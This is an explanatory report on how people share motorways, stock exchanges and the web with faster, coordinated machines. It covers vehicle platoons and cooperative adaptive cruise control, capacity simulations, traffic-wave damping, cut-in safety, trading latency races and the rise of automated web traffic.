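# People and coordinated machines on shared roads, markets and networks

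## What changes when people share a system with faster, coordinated machines?

On roads, stock exchanges and the internet, many users compete for the same space, trades or server capacity, and what one user does affects the rest. People now share these systems with trading programs, software agents that visit websites on someone's behalf, and automated vehicles, whose software controls speed and steering. These machines respond faster than people do. Some also exchange data with one another, and some carry out decisions that a single operator makes for all of them.

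On a motorway, cars can follow one another very closely if each one radios its speed and braking to the car behind. Engineers call such a string a platoon. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.3 seconds as the shortest known time gap in experiments with platoons of dissimilar real vehicles. At 90 km/h, that gap is 7.5 metres. A human driver in the next lane who needs the coming exit has to find a way through the platoon or wait for it to pass.

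People's orders wait on the London Stock Exchange alongside those of trading programs. In autumn 2015, these programs raced one another an average of 537 times a day over each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British listed companies. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, found that the winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

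In the third case, by contrast, Cloudflare restricted some automated access to websites. The company handles traffic between websites and their visitors, and more than 20% of the web uses its network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. On 15 September 2026, it changed the default settings for newly joining sites. On pages with ads, those settings block software agents and programs that collect text for training AI models, but allow search engines. Cloudflare's reasoning, given in *Your site, your rules* (2026), is that an ad shows the page's owner wanted a person to see it.

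Each case raises three questions: whether the machines' efficiency leaves less room for people (exclusion), how dangerous it is for a person to enter a space that runs at machine speed (hazard), and whom the rules let through first (priority). The same system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a platoon might free up road space overall and still be dangerous to merge into.

### Speed, shared information and joint decision

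Fast, coordinated machines can have three distinct advantages, though people often treat speed and coordination as one thing. The first is low latency, which means a short delay between an event and a participant's response to it. The second is shared information, which means that data from one machine reaches the others, so a car can know about braking that its own sensors cannot detect. The third is joint decision, which means that one operator chooses the actions of many machines together and will accept a loss for one of them if the group gains.

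A platoon has all three, though its vehicles may decide little jointly. The usual controller is cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which keeps a set time gap using radar and data radioed from the vehicles ahead. With radar alone, a follower can detect a change in the gap only after it has begun. The radio message can include the acceleration that the car in front is about to apply, so the follower can start braking almost at once.

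How closely the cars may follow depends on latency. Traffic engineers measure following in headway, the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point. (Headway includes the length of the car and the time gap does not: for 5-metre cars at 90 km/h, a gap of 0.3 seconds is a headway of 0.5.) If the cars follow too closely for their delays, a small correction by the first car grows as it passes down the string, until the last cars brake hard. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024), in *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles*, work out how radio delay limits the shortest headway that avoids this. One such limit, which Massow and colleagues quote from earlier work, is simply

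shortest time gap = τ + θ,

where τ is the lag of the car's engine and brakes and θ is the radio delay, with τ the larger of the two. For illustration, a lag of 0.3 seconds and a delay of 0.1 would allow a gap of 0.4 seconds. Doubling the radio delay would raise it to 0.5.

Some truck platoons have a designated leader that coordinates the rest, but the cars of Massow and colleagues have none. They split an overlong platoon by following a rule that engineers fixed in advance, rather than by making a joint decision. Each car receives data only from the car directly in front, including a count of the vehicles ahead, and adds one before passing the count back. The car at which the count exceeds the permitted length splits the platoon by dropping back to a larger gap.

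High-frequency traders, the firms whose programs trade fastest, have speed but do not act together. Speed helps them because of how an exchange handles its limit order book, the continuous list of offers to buy and sell. The exchange serves the best price first and, at equal prices, the offer that arrived first. Suppose Ann offers shares at £10.00 at noon, and Ben offers some at the same price a second later. The next buyer at £10.00 gets Ann's shares. Now suppose public news raises the shares' value to £10.05. Ann and Ben try to cancel their offers while several trading firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, so somebody wins the race even if everyone read the same news at the same instant. Trading against an out-of-date price for profit before its owner can cancel it is called latency arbitrage. The firms are rivals in these races, since Aquilina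 and colleagues found that the few that win most of them also lose most of them.

An operator that chooses routes for a whole fleet can change other people's travel times even if its vehicles drive no faster than theirs. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated 1,000 drivers who choose every day between two routes across a river. After 200 days they replaced some of the drivers with automated vehicles under one operator. These vehicles drive just as people do and form no platoons. The operator has full data on travel times and a forecast of what the human drivers will choose, and it can divide the fleet between the routes before anyone sets off. The human drivers know only the trips they have made themselves. With these advantages, the fleet lengthened people's trips under some strategies and shortened them under others.

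A software agent on the web can request pages far faster than a person can click, but it normally works for one user and need not share a plan with other people's agents.

### How far apart the time scales are

Estimates of drivers' braking reaction times vary. Accident reconstruction experts use 0.8 to 1.3 seconds, according to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (2024). *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* (2026) gives an average of 1.25 to 1.5 seconds, along with the 2.5 seconds that American road designers assume to allow for slow or surprised drivers. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because one is measured from when a reaction becomes necessary and the other from when the driver perceives the hazard.

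*Research on Connected Vehicle Technology* (2024), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives a rate of ten safety messages a second for cars with radios. A following car's latest data may therefore be a tenth of a second old before any transmission delay. In tests, radio performance fell with 250 devices within 300 metres of one another, and under such congestion the system has to send messages less often. Delay can also stop the vehicles from cooperating. In *ColosSUMO* (2024), an emulation of a platoon on a mobile network, the vehicles kept about 5 metres apart until message delay passed 0.3 seconds, when the controller dropped the radio data and switched to radar.

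| Event | Time | Distance a car covers meanwhile at 90 km/h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's braking response, accident reconstruction | 0.8–1.3 s | 20–33 m | *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* |
| Driver's average response to a hazard | 1.25–1.5 s | 31–38 m | *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis* |
| Interval between a car's radio messages | 0.1 s | 2.5 m | NHTSA |
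| Fastest reaction of a trading firm to an exchange message | 29 millionths of a second | 0.7 mm | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Most common winning margin in a trading race | 5–10 millionths of a second | 0.1–0.3 mm | Aquilina and colleagues |

In the 1.25 seconds a driver takes to brake, a platoon can exchange about twelve radio messages. That delay is a serious handicap at a gap of 7.5 metres, but the platoon also has to wait for tyres and brakes, and a careful driver can leave a margin. On the exchange the equivalent ratio is about 43,000 to one, and people can't make up the difference by paying closer attention. They can still trade there, but they can't compete in trades decided by speed.

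### Two roads and one operator

Joint decision is the least intuitive of the three advantages. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 drivers travel to the same town each morning by one of two roads. The long road always takes 30 minutes. The short road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 40 cars on it.

If each driver picks the road that is quicker for them, the short road fills until it takes as long as the long one. That happens at 800 cars, since 10 + 800/40 = 30 minutes. Every driver then spends 30 minutes, and none can save time by switching roads. Traffic researchers call this the user equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium.

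If only 400 cars took the short road, their drivers would need 20 minutes and the other 600 would still need 30. The average trip would fall to 26 minutes, and no one would be worse off than before. No other division of the cars gives a lower average, so this one is the system optimum, the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time for all vehicles together. Drivers would not keep to it on their own, because each of the 600 could save almost ten minutes by switching to the short road.

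Now go back to the equilibrium and let one operator control 500 of the 800 cars on the short road. An independent driver who moves to the long road gains nothing. If the operator moves one car there, that car also gains nothing, but each of the other 499 saves 1.5 seconds, and the fleet as a whole saves about 12 minutes. The operator has a reason to act where no single driver has one, and quick reflexes have no part in it. (The 300 independent drivers on the short road save 1.5 seconds each as well, until others notice and move in.)

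How much an operator can do depends on the share of vehicles on the road that are automated, called the penetration rate. In this example, a fleet of five cars could hardly have any effect. A high penetration rate does not by itself mean much coordination, because automated vehicles need not belong to a fleet or exchange data.

### Hand-written rules, learned policies and language models

Much of the software in these systems is not what most people now call AI. The controller that Ma and colleagues study is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from the acceleration of the car ahead, the difference in speed, and the error in spacing. Engineers choose the weight of each. The controller of Massow and colleagues is more elaborate. It repeatedly predicts the car's motion from equations and picks the inputs that best hold the gap, but people wrote the equations and the goal.

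Latency arbitrage requires even less thought. Aquilina and colleagues describe the opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that firms compete for them mainly on speed. Firms put their trading algorithms directly into hardware to save time.

A learned policy is a rule that a program develops by trying many actions, usually in simulation, and adjusting based on the score it receives. Researchers have begun to train routing policies for whole cities this way. The fleet in Jamróz and colleagues' study is simpler. It divides its vehicles between the two routes to suit a goal the researchers set, such as the shortest total time for the fleet.

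Language-model agents are the newest kind. They run on models trained on large amounts of text, and can read a page and choose what to click next. Cloudflare (2026) uses "agent" for automated activity "acting in real time on a person's behalf". This covers chatbots that fetch a page to answer a question and programs that operate a browser. Cloudflare counts search and training crawlers separately.

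When an automated car closes the gap a driver is trying to merge into, it makes no difference to the driver whether a person wrote the car's rule or a program learned it. A written formula is easier to predict, though, because an engineer can work out from it how the car will respond when someone cuts in, while a learned policy usually has to be tested case by case.

### How common these machines are in late 2026

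Automated visitors now make more web requests than people do. *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) reported that they made 57.5% of requests in Cloudflare's June 2026 data. Two other security firms, Thales and HUMAN Security, also find that more than half of traffic is automated, according to The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported that the automated share was still above half and that AI agents were its fastest-growing part.

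It is easy to read too much into these figures. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the data "a bit messy", and SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that ordinary bots such as search crawlers overtook people more than a decade ago, so it is doubtful that June was the first crossing. The traffic may also not be mostly agents working for someone. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for AI training, according to Weiss and colleagues. The Next Web reports growth of nearly 8,000% in a year for agents that click, fill in forms and buy things, but they started from almost nothing, so the growth rate is little guide to their share of traffic. Cloudflare also has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for managing bots. Still, agents are common enough that Cloudflare gave site owners separate controls for them in November,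 according to its *See the agents, set the terms* (2026).

The change came earlier in finance. People on trading floors and at desks handled the large majority of transactions as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s. In 2021, Aquilina and colleagues described the markets for most major kinds of asset as almost entirely electronic. People can still type orders into an electronic market, but the volume of messages leaves little doubt that machines send most of them. In the 2015 data, the London exchange and its users sent each other about 150,000 messages a day for each share.

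Coordinated driving is much further behind. In October 2026 Massow and colleagues presented what they believe is the first demonstration of ordinary production cars pulling away from a traffic light less than 3 metres apart using data from only the car in front. They had to fit the cars with the system themselves, and they expect it to benefit traffic only when a high share of vehicles has it. Motorists therefore rarely meet a platoon today, and most evidence about sharing a road with many platoons comes from models, simulators and test tracks.

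## How much road capacity do vehicle platoons add when people still drive?

A motorway lane carries more cars an hour when they follow one another more closely, which is the main reason engineers want platoons. Most of the gain comes only when a large share of cars can join one. In the main models and simulations, capacity rises by only 2 to 5% when one car in five can join a platoon, and by 50% or more when every car can. A few automated cars can also help traffic by doing the opposite, leaving a larger gap than the drivers around them.

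American researchers and carmakers drove platoons at high speed on Interstate 15 in San Diego in 1997 (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The programme ended soon afterwards, when federal research budgets tightened.

### How a car holds a short gap

Many times a second, the CACC software calculates how much the engine or brakes should accelerate or slow the car. It uses the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead, how quickly that distance is changing, and the acceleration that the car ahead transmits by radio.

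The target is usually a constant time gap, so the distance grows with speed:

target distance = r + T·v,

where v is the car's speed, T is the time gap, and r is the distance the cars keep at a standstill. With r = 2 metres and T = 0.7 seconds, the target at 90 km/h is 19.5 metres. A simple control law is then

acceleration = k₁·e + k₂·w + k₃·a,

where e is the actual distance minus the target, w is the speed of the car ahead minus the follower's own, and a is the acceleration of the car ahead. The k₁ term corrects the distance, the k₂ term matches the speeds, and the k₃ term copies part of the front car's acceleration. Without a radio, k₃ is zero and the system is ordinary adaptive cruise control, which many new cars already have.

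A platoon is string stable if a braking disturbance shrinks, or at least does not grow, as it passes down the string. To test this, suppose the front car's speed swings gently up and down at frequency ω. The follower's speed swings at the same frequency, and |Γ(ω)| is the size of its swing divided by the size of the front car's. The condition is

|Γ(ω)| ≤ 1 for every ω.

Any pattern of braking is a sum of such swings, so it is enough to check them one frequency at a time. For the control law above, with instant brakes and no radio delay,

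Γ(ω) = (k₁ + k₂s + k₃s²) / (k₁ + (k₂ + k₁T)s + s²), where s = iω.

If k₃ lies between 0 and 1, comparing the sizes of the top and bottom reduces the condition to

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2(1 − k₃).

The radio makes the right-hand side smaller, so a smaller T will do. For example, take k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.6. With radar alone, the gap has to be at least 1.13 seconds. If the follower also copies 80% of the front car's acceleration, 0.30 seconds is enough. Now set the gap at 0.7 seconds and let the first car's speed swing by 5 km/h every 13 seconds. With radar alone the swing grows by about 9% at each car and exceeds 11 km/h after ten cars. With the radio it dies down to about half a kilometre an hour. (Real brakes and radios take time, so the limit on the gap that Massow and colleagues quote, lag plus radio delay, applies as well.)

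*Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) cites research suggesting that a line of cars with ordinary adaptive cruise control fails the stability condition and could lower capacity. According to the paper, CACC could cut the average time gap between cars from about 1.4 seconds in manual driving to about 0.7.

### From headway to capacity

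The average time between successive cars, called the headway, determines a lane's capacity. With a headway of H seconds, the lane carries 3,600/H cars an hour, so a headway of 1.8 seconds gives 2,000 cars an hour.

In mixed traffic, a car with CACC can keep its short headway only behind another equipped car, because it needs the radio data. Suppose a share p of cars have CACC and the cars arrive in random order. The chance that a given car has it is p, and the chance that the car in front has it too is also p. Both are true for a fraction p² of the cars. If h_c is the short headway and h_h the human one, then

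mean headway = p²·h_c + (1 − p²)·h_h.

With h_h = 1.8 seconds and h_c = 0.9 seconds, capacity is 2,000 cars an hour at p = 0%, about 2,040 at 20%, 2,290 at 50%, 2,940 at 80% and 4,000 at 100%. Equipping the first half of the cars raises capacity by fewer than 300 cars an hour, and equipping the second half raises it by more than 1,700.

The order of the cars matters as much as how many have CACC. If half the cars have it and the two kinds alternate perfectly, no equipped car ever follows another, and capacity stays at 2,000 cars an hour. In random order, capacity is 2,290. If all the equipped cars travel in one group, nearly every one keeps the short headway and capacity reaches 2,670. Grouping replaces p² in the formula with p, so it multiplies the gain from random order most when equipped cars are rare. At a share of 20%, it raises the gain from about 40 cars an hour to about 220.

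A road authority can therefore add capacity without equipping more cars with CACC, by grouping the cars that already have it, for example in dedicated lanes. In the formula, human drivers lose nothing from this, since they keep their usual headway and the lane as a whole carries more cars. But the formula measures only how many cars pass a point, not whether a person can get into or out of the lane.

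Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani derive the p² formula and a more optimistic one in *Capacity Modeling and Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*. The optimistic formula assumes that an automated car can follow any vehicle closely. In their figures, capacity rises from 1,900 cars an hour with human drivers to 4,500 with automated cars at a headway of about 0.8 seconds. When half the cars are automated, the p² formula gives about 2,220 and the optimistic one about 2,670. In the optimistic model the order of the cars doesn't affect capacity, so there is no reason to separate automated cars from human drivers. However, this requires sensors good enough to follow closely without radio, and Lazar and colleagues thought it unclear whether all automated cars would have them.

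Putting radio transmitters in cars that people drive is a cheaper way to get some of the same benefit. A person can then lead a platoon while still driving. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, putting a transmitter in every manually driven car raised capacity from 2,209 to 2,293 cars an hour per lane at a CACC share of 20%, and from 2,415 to 2,492 at 40%. These gains of 3 to 4% are well below what the formula predicts, but they don't require moving anyone to another lane.

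### What the traffic simulations found

The formula leaves out lane changes, differences between drivers and limits on platoon length, all of which Liu and colleagues included. Teams in Berkeley and Delft built separate simulators and adjusted the simulated human drivers to match recorded traffic on a 13-mile stretch of motorway near Sacramento. They then simulated a four-lane motorway, at first with no cars joining or leaving. Platoons were limited to ten cars and kept 1.5 seconds apart.

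| Share of cars with CACC | Formula, random order | Formula, one group | Berkeley simulation | Delft simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,120 | 2,124 |
| 20% | 2,041 | 2,222 | 2,209 | 2,222 |
| 40% | 2,174 | 2,500 | 2,415 | 2,353 |
| 60% | 2,439 | 2,857 | 2,723 | 2,620 |
| 80% | 2,941 | 3,333 | 3,106 | 3,092 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,465 | 3,824 |

All figures are cars an hour per lane. The simulated capacities climb slowly at first and faster later, as the formula predicts. At 100% they stop short of 4,000, partly because the car at the head of each platoon has to keep a longer gap. In the formula, a headway of 1.8 seconds for every tenth car would by itself bring 4,000 down to about 3,640. (In their abstract, Liu and colleagues put the maximum lower, at 3,080. The table uses their detailed results.)

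The two simulators agree closely up to 80%, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both use the same model of how CACC cars follow one another. An error in that model would affect both. However, the model is based on measurements from real CACC cars.

A later American simulation gave a smaller gain. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Microscopic Simulation and Field Tests on I-95 Express Lanes in Northern Virginia* models a single reserved lane with an entrance ramp, where cars formed platoons, adjusted their speed together and made room for merging cars. When every car had the system, capacity rose 54%, from 2,073 to 3,190 cars an hour. Government researchers then drove test vehicles on the real I-95 lanes, and the platoon kept a spacing equivalent to more than 3,600 cars an hour. This shows that vehicles can hold such a spacing over a long stretch of motorway, but it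 is poor evidence about mixed traffic because the road was closed for most of the runs and only lightly used for the rest. To imitate the effect of other traffic, the lead vehicle followed speeds taken from the simulation.

A much larger estimate still appears in *Quantifying Highway Flow Improvements via CACC-Based Truck Platooning* (Karbasi, Wang and Yang, 2026), which reports that truck platoons can increase flow by up to 200%, which would triple it. That figure also comes from simulations, and it is the maximum, for roads with many trucks and large platoons, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast for an ordinary motorway.

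### Ramps take back part of the gain

Dense platoons make it harder for drivers to get on and off a motorway. In the Berkeley simulation, when every car had CACC, each lane carried 3,465 cars an hour with no merging traffic. This fell by 15%, to 2,934, when 1,500 cars an hour joined from an on-ramp. With only human drivers, the same ramp traffic reduced the flow by 2%, although the total was much lower, at 2,074.

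When few cars have CACC, it can slightly increase delay at a busy on-ramp. In one Delft scenario, with 2,000 cars an hour in each motorway lane and 1,200 an hour joining, the average delay was 9% longer when 20% of cars had CACC than when none did. Liu and colleagues suggest that drivers had to switch CACC off to let others in, and then kept the longer gap of manual driving. When every car had CACC, delay in this scenario was about 90% lower than with human drivers alone.

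Exits were the bigger problem. Up to a CACC share of 60%, a fifth of the traffic could leave at one exit without causing a jam. When every car had CACC, the limit was between 5 and 10%. When a quarter of the traffic wanted to leave, the motorway carried fewer cars if all of them had CACC (1,864 an hour per lane) than if none did (1,962). Drivers could not find a gap in the packed lanes, so they forced their way across at the last moment, and the braking spread backwards. Since every car in that scenario had CACC, close spacing can make it hard to exit for the platoon's own users as well as for the people driving beside it.

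Shorter platoons with more space between them leave room to change lanes but can reduce capacity. Liu and colleagues tested this with every car equipped for platooning and 500 cars an hour using each ramp. With one second between platoons, flow near the on-ramp rose from 3,105 cars an hour per lane for platoons of five to 3,465 for platoons of fifteen, then fell to 2,824 for platoons of twenty-five. Up to a point, then, leaving people room to merge increases flow. Liu and colleagues recommend a maximum of 10 to 15 cars per platoon, with 1 to 1.5 seconds between platoons.

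### How a few cars can calm everyone's traffic

Heavy traffic often stops and starts without an accident or junction. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of braking travels backwards along the road. This is string instability in human driving. A single car can interrupt the wave by holding the average speed of the traffic and letting the gap in front grow and shrink, so the cars behind don't have to brake.

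Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using a circular, single-lane track 260 metres around. They spaced 21 or 22 cars evenly on it and asked the drivers to follow the car ahead and catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves formed within three minutes in every trial. The researchers then changed how only one of the cars drove.

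| Trial | Who controlled that car's speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Cars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software, with a target speed from an observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| B | A trained human driver, with a target speed from an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| C | Software using only the car's own measurements | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

In trial A, hard braking fell from 8.58 events per car per kilometre to 0.12. The best target speed was 7.5 metres a second (27 km/h), which matched the average speed of the traffic. At 8 metres a second, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and braking, and the wave came back.

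The trials give strong evidence of smoother, more economical driving but weaker evidence of extra capacity. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best controlled period, which makes the result look better than it is. In trial A, flow was even higher after the researchers switched the software off (2,133 cars an hour, against 2,085 in the best controlled period). In trial C, flow was 2,160 cars an hour before the wave appeared and never returned to that level while the software was on.

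In Trial B a person did the job, so it didn't require machine reflexes. The driver needed to know the average speed of the traffic, which a motorist in a queue normally can't see, and had to resist closing the gap. Software makes both easier, partly because impatience doesn't affect it.

A ring is also an unusually favourable place to try this, because nobody can overtake or move into the gap. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, note that ring experiments produced about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as on real motorways.

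### The test on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a group of universities and carmakers, tested wave damping in ordinary rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Lee and colleagues describe the design, in which the team used 100 Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota cars and replaced the behaviour of their standard cruise control, while people still steered. A central program, the Speed Planner, combined data from the cars with a commercial traffic feed and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Software in the car then calculated a safe acceleration.

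The fleet therefore had shared information and a form of joint decision-making, but it relied little on speed. The cars reported their positions every second, while the commercial feed was about three minutes old. That delay was acceptable because a traffic wave moves slowly and a car needs to know about it well before reaching it.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed result in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*. They followed one automated Toyota in the third of four lanes on one morning of the test, using 276 roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle. They compared traffic up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car, which it could not affect, with traffic up to 400 metres behind. The variance of speed, a measure of how much speeds differ from their average, was 52% lower behind the car. In another lane, which had no automated car, the wave did not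 weaken.

The effect faded within about 600 metres behind the car, where oscillations began again. Over the full 1,400 metres behind it, speed variance was 5% higher than in front. If dense traffic has a car every 20 metres, 600 metres holds about 30 cars, so about one car in 30 would have to be automated to calm a whole lane. Hayat and colleagues expected the fleet to make up 1 to 3% of traffic on the day, while Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* puts the share at about 5%. Hayat and colleagues' analysis also covers a single car passing through a single wave, and a before-and-after comparison along one lane can't rule out that the wave was weakening anyway.

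Estimates of the savings have fallen as the conditions became more realistic. Ji and colleagues cite results for a controller trained by trial and error, one of the methods the Nashville team used. It cut carbon dioxide by 35% when researchers ran it on recorded motorway data, but by 12 to 16% in field data. Their own estimate uses nine weeks of rush-hour traffic on the same part of Interstate 24. They reconstructed cars' trips from measured speeds, then calculated the smoothest trip each car could have made with the same start, finish and travel time, without ever dropping more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind its original position. These smoother trips would have cut carbon dioxide by 10 to 14% for passenger cars, depending on the lane, and by about twice as much for trucks. These savings assume perfect smoothing, and no fleet has yet achieved them across a whole motorway.

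The calculation holds travel time fixed, so none of that saving comes from faster trips. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician who helped lead the Nashville test, said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that the vehicles "will not eliminate congestion". He expected steadier journeys and lower fuel use for every vehicle on the road, including those without the technology.

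Wave damping thus needs long gaps, the opposite of a platoon's close spacing. Absorbing a wave completely can take a gap of up to 320 metres, according to Ji and colleagues. In earlier field experiments, some drivers moved into the gap ahead of the automated car, and impatient drivers behind it tailgated. On Interstate 24, a close cut-in could switch off the Toyota's controller, and its driver then had to restore the gap manually.

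## What happens when a human driver cuts into or overtakes a platoon?

A driver who needs an exit on the far side of a platoon can wait for it to pass, overtake it, or move into the gap between two of its vehicles, which engineers call a cut-in. On Dutch motorways, cars have cut in between two platooning trucks about a second apart without a collision, though trained drivers were ready to take over. In a simulator where the platoon did not make room, 80% of attempts to enter a 0.6-second gap ended in a crash, as did 16% of attempts to enter a 1.4-second gap. Overtaking is most dangerous on roads with one lane in each direction, where a driver may need a minute and a half to get past a long truck platoon.

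### How much room a cut-in leaves

In a platoon travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) with gaps of 0.6 seconds, the vehicles are 18 metres apart. A 4.5-metre car that moves into the middle of a gap has 6.75 metres in front of it and 6.75 metres behind, or a little over 0.2 seconds each way. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake, the car travels 45 metres before it starts to slow.

A car that cuts into a platoon 6.7 metres behind the vehicle in front does no harm while everyone keeps the same speed. But if the vehicle in front brakes firmly, at 5 m/s², just after the car has moved in, the gap shrinks by ½ × 5 × 1.5² = 5.6 metres during the driver's 1.5-second reaction time. The car is then closing at 7.5 metres a second, so it covers the last 1.1 metres and hits the vehicle about 0.15 seconds later, even if the driver now brakes equally hard.

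How hard the vehicle behind the car must brake depends on how quickly the platoon reacts. Suppose the car enters 5 metres a second slower than the platoon, and the vehicle behind has 6.75 metres to lose that speed. If it brakes at once, a gentle 1.9 m/s² is enough. If the software needs half a second to recognise the car, the vehicle must brake at 2.9 m/s². After a full second, it must brake at 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking.

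A platoon's fast reactions can protect a driver who cuts in from being hit by the vehicle behind, but they do little to keep the driver from hitting the vehicle in front. The driver has to drop back to a safe distance, which is possible only if the platoon makes room.

### How a platoon reopens the gap

In 2022 the Dutch research organisation TNO drove two platooning trucks on motorways between Rotterdam and Venlo for the Dutch infrastructure ministry. *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues, 2023) explains how the rear truck detected a cut-in. It measured the distance to the vehicle directly ahead with radar and cameras, and calculated its distance from the front truck using the GPS position that the front truck sent by radio. Normally the two distances agree. When a car moves in between the trucks, only the measured distance suddenly drops, and the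 software treats the mismatch as a cut-in.

The rear truck then stopped using the radio data and followed the car with ordinary adaptive cruise control. This needs a longer gap, so the software raised the target gap, for example from 1.0 second to 1.5 seconds.

In one recorded case at 80 km/h, a car cut in and reduced the rear truck's gap from 1.0 second to 0.55 seconds, or from about 22 metres to 12. The truck slowed, but after seven seconds the gap had grown only to 0.9 seconds (20 metres). The car then moved into the next lane. The truck kept dropping back until its driver switched CACC on again two and a half seconds later, then sped up to rejoin the front truck.

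The software opened the gap gradually, and only after it detected a vehicle in the truck's own lane. When people drove the trucks manually, they braked more gently for cut-ins than the software did. Hogema and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the drivers saw the other vehicle coming and slowed earlier.

### Crashes in the Virginia simulator

Researchers at the University of Virginia asked 11 people to change lanes through a simulated platoon of eight vehicles that did not make room. They described the results of the 320 runs in Roads & Bridges' *How does a human interact with platooning automated vehicles?* For comparison with the example above, the table also gives the space that a 4.5-metre car would have at 30 metres a second.

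| Gap | Length at 30 m/s | Space in front of and behind the car | Runs ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 18 m | 6.75 m | 80% |
| 0.8 s | 24 m | 9.75 m | 59% |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | 12.75 m | 39% |
| 1.4 s | 42 m | 18.75 m | 16% |

(The researchers call these spacings headways. If they counted the length of a vehicle as part of the headway, the real gaps were shorter than the table shows.)

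The researchers also classed a run as unsafe if the car came within 1.75 metres of a platoon vehicle. That happened in every run with a 0.6-second gap and in 38% of runs with a 1.4-second gap. They concluded that none of the gaps was safe enough for a driver to cross the platoon.

The study's main limit is that the researchers built the platoon not to yield. The results show how hard it is to merge into a gap that stays the same size, so they can't be used to predict the crash rate for a platoon that falls back as the Dutch truck did. The participants also had little choice but to try to merge. One of them said that in a real car she "definitely wouldn't have [merged]" at gaps below one second. At those gaps, the platoon would make a driver like her miss the exit rather than crash.

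The result at 1.4 seconds is another reason to doubt the absolute crash rates. One in six lane changes in the simulator ended in a crash at that gap, which is about the average gap in manual driving, according to figures that Liu and colleagues cite. Real drivers crash far less often. Some of the difference is because human drivers often make room for a car that signals, but the simulator may also have made it harder to judge distance. The sharp rise in crashes at shorter gaps is more believable than the rate at any one gap.

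### Cut-ins on real roads

The Dutch trucks drove on 20 test days, with gaps of 1.0 to 1.5 seconds when using cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC). Vehicles cut in ahead of the rear truck about 12 times an hour and ahead of the front truck about 69 times. (A breakdown by stretch of road gives lower rates, of 4 to 13 and 35 to 50.) Hogema and colleagues attribute the difference to the large gap that usually opened in front of the pair, because the trucks kept to 80 km/h while most traffic went faster. For the rear truck, the rate did not differ significantly between CACC, ordinary adaptive cruise control and manual driving, so platooning at these gaps did not noticeably encourage or deter cut-ins.

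Few of the cut-ins were severe. The researchers judged severity by time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the truck is closing on it. The lowest values were about 9 to 13 seconds, far above the 3.5-second threshold often used to identify a conflict. The rear truck's peak deceleration during a cut-in averaged 0.15 m/s², less than a truck's deceleration when its driver lifts off the accelerator.

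Time to collision can miss a dangerous cut-in. If a car pulls in a few metres ahead of a truck and is travelling faster, the gap is growing, so the measure registers no danger. The car's driver would still be in danger if the front truck braked. Most of the traffic was faster than the trucks, so many of the cut-ins were probably of this kind.

Hogema and colleagues' summary reports no near-incidents, but the logbooks list two "rather critical" events, one of them a cut-in from the right. People also did much to keep the trial safe. Each truck had a specially trained driver, an operator rode in the rear truck, and all three stayed in voice contact about nearby traffic. The logbooks record at least ten occasions when a driver overrode the system to let others merge. The trial is good evidence that a supervised pair of trucks can share a motorway at these gaps, but weaker evidence that software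 can make room for other vehicles by itself.

Cut-ins also made it harder to keep a platoon together. Half of the periods of CACC driving lasted about 30 seconds or less, and cut-ins between the trucks caused 16% of the interruptions. Other causes included system errors, drivers braking and drivers failing to answer a prompt that checked their attention.

*Analysis of Car Cut-ins Between Trucks Based on Existing Naturalistic Driving Data* (2022) uses a much larger American dataset, covering 2.1 million miles of recorded truck driving, to examine about 18,500 cases in which a car moved between two trucks. Cut-ins were more likely when the gap was longer than 23.5 metres, which is about 0.8 seconds at 30 metres a second. Afterwards, the rear truck often had to brake and fall back another 15.5 metres from the lead truck.

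The recordings were of ordinary truck driving, so motorists might treat a recognisable platoon differently. If the pattern holds, a platoon with very short gaps would face fewer cut-ins, but each one would leave less room for error. A low number of cut-ins would then be a poor sign of safety, because it could also mean that drivers who needed to change lanes had given up.

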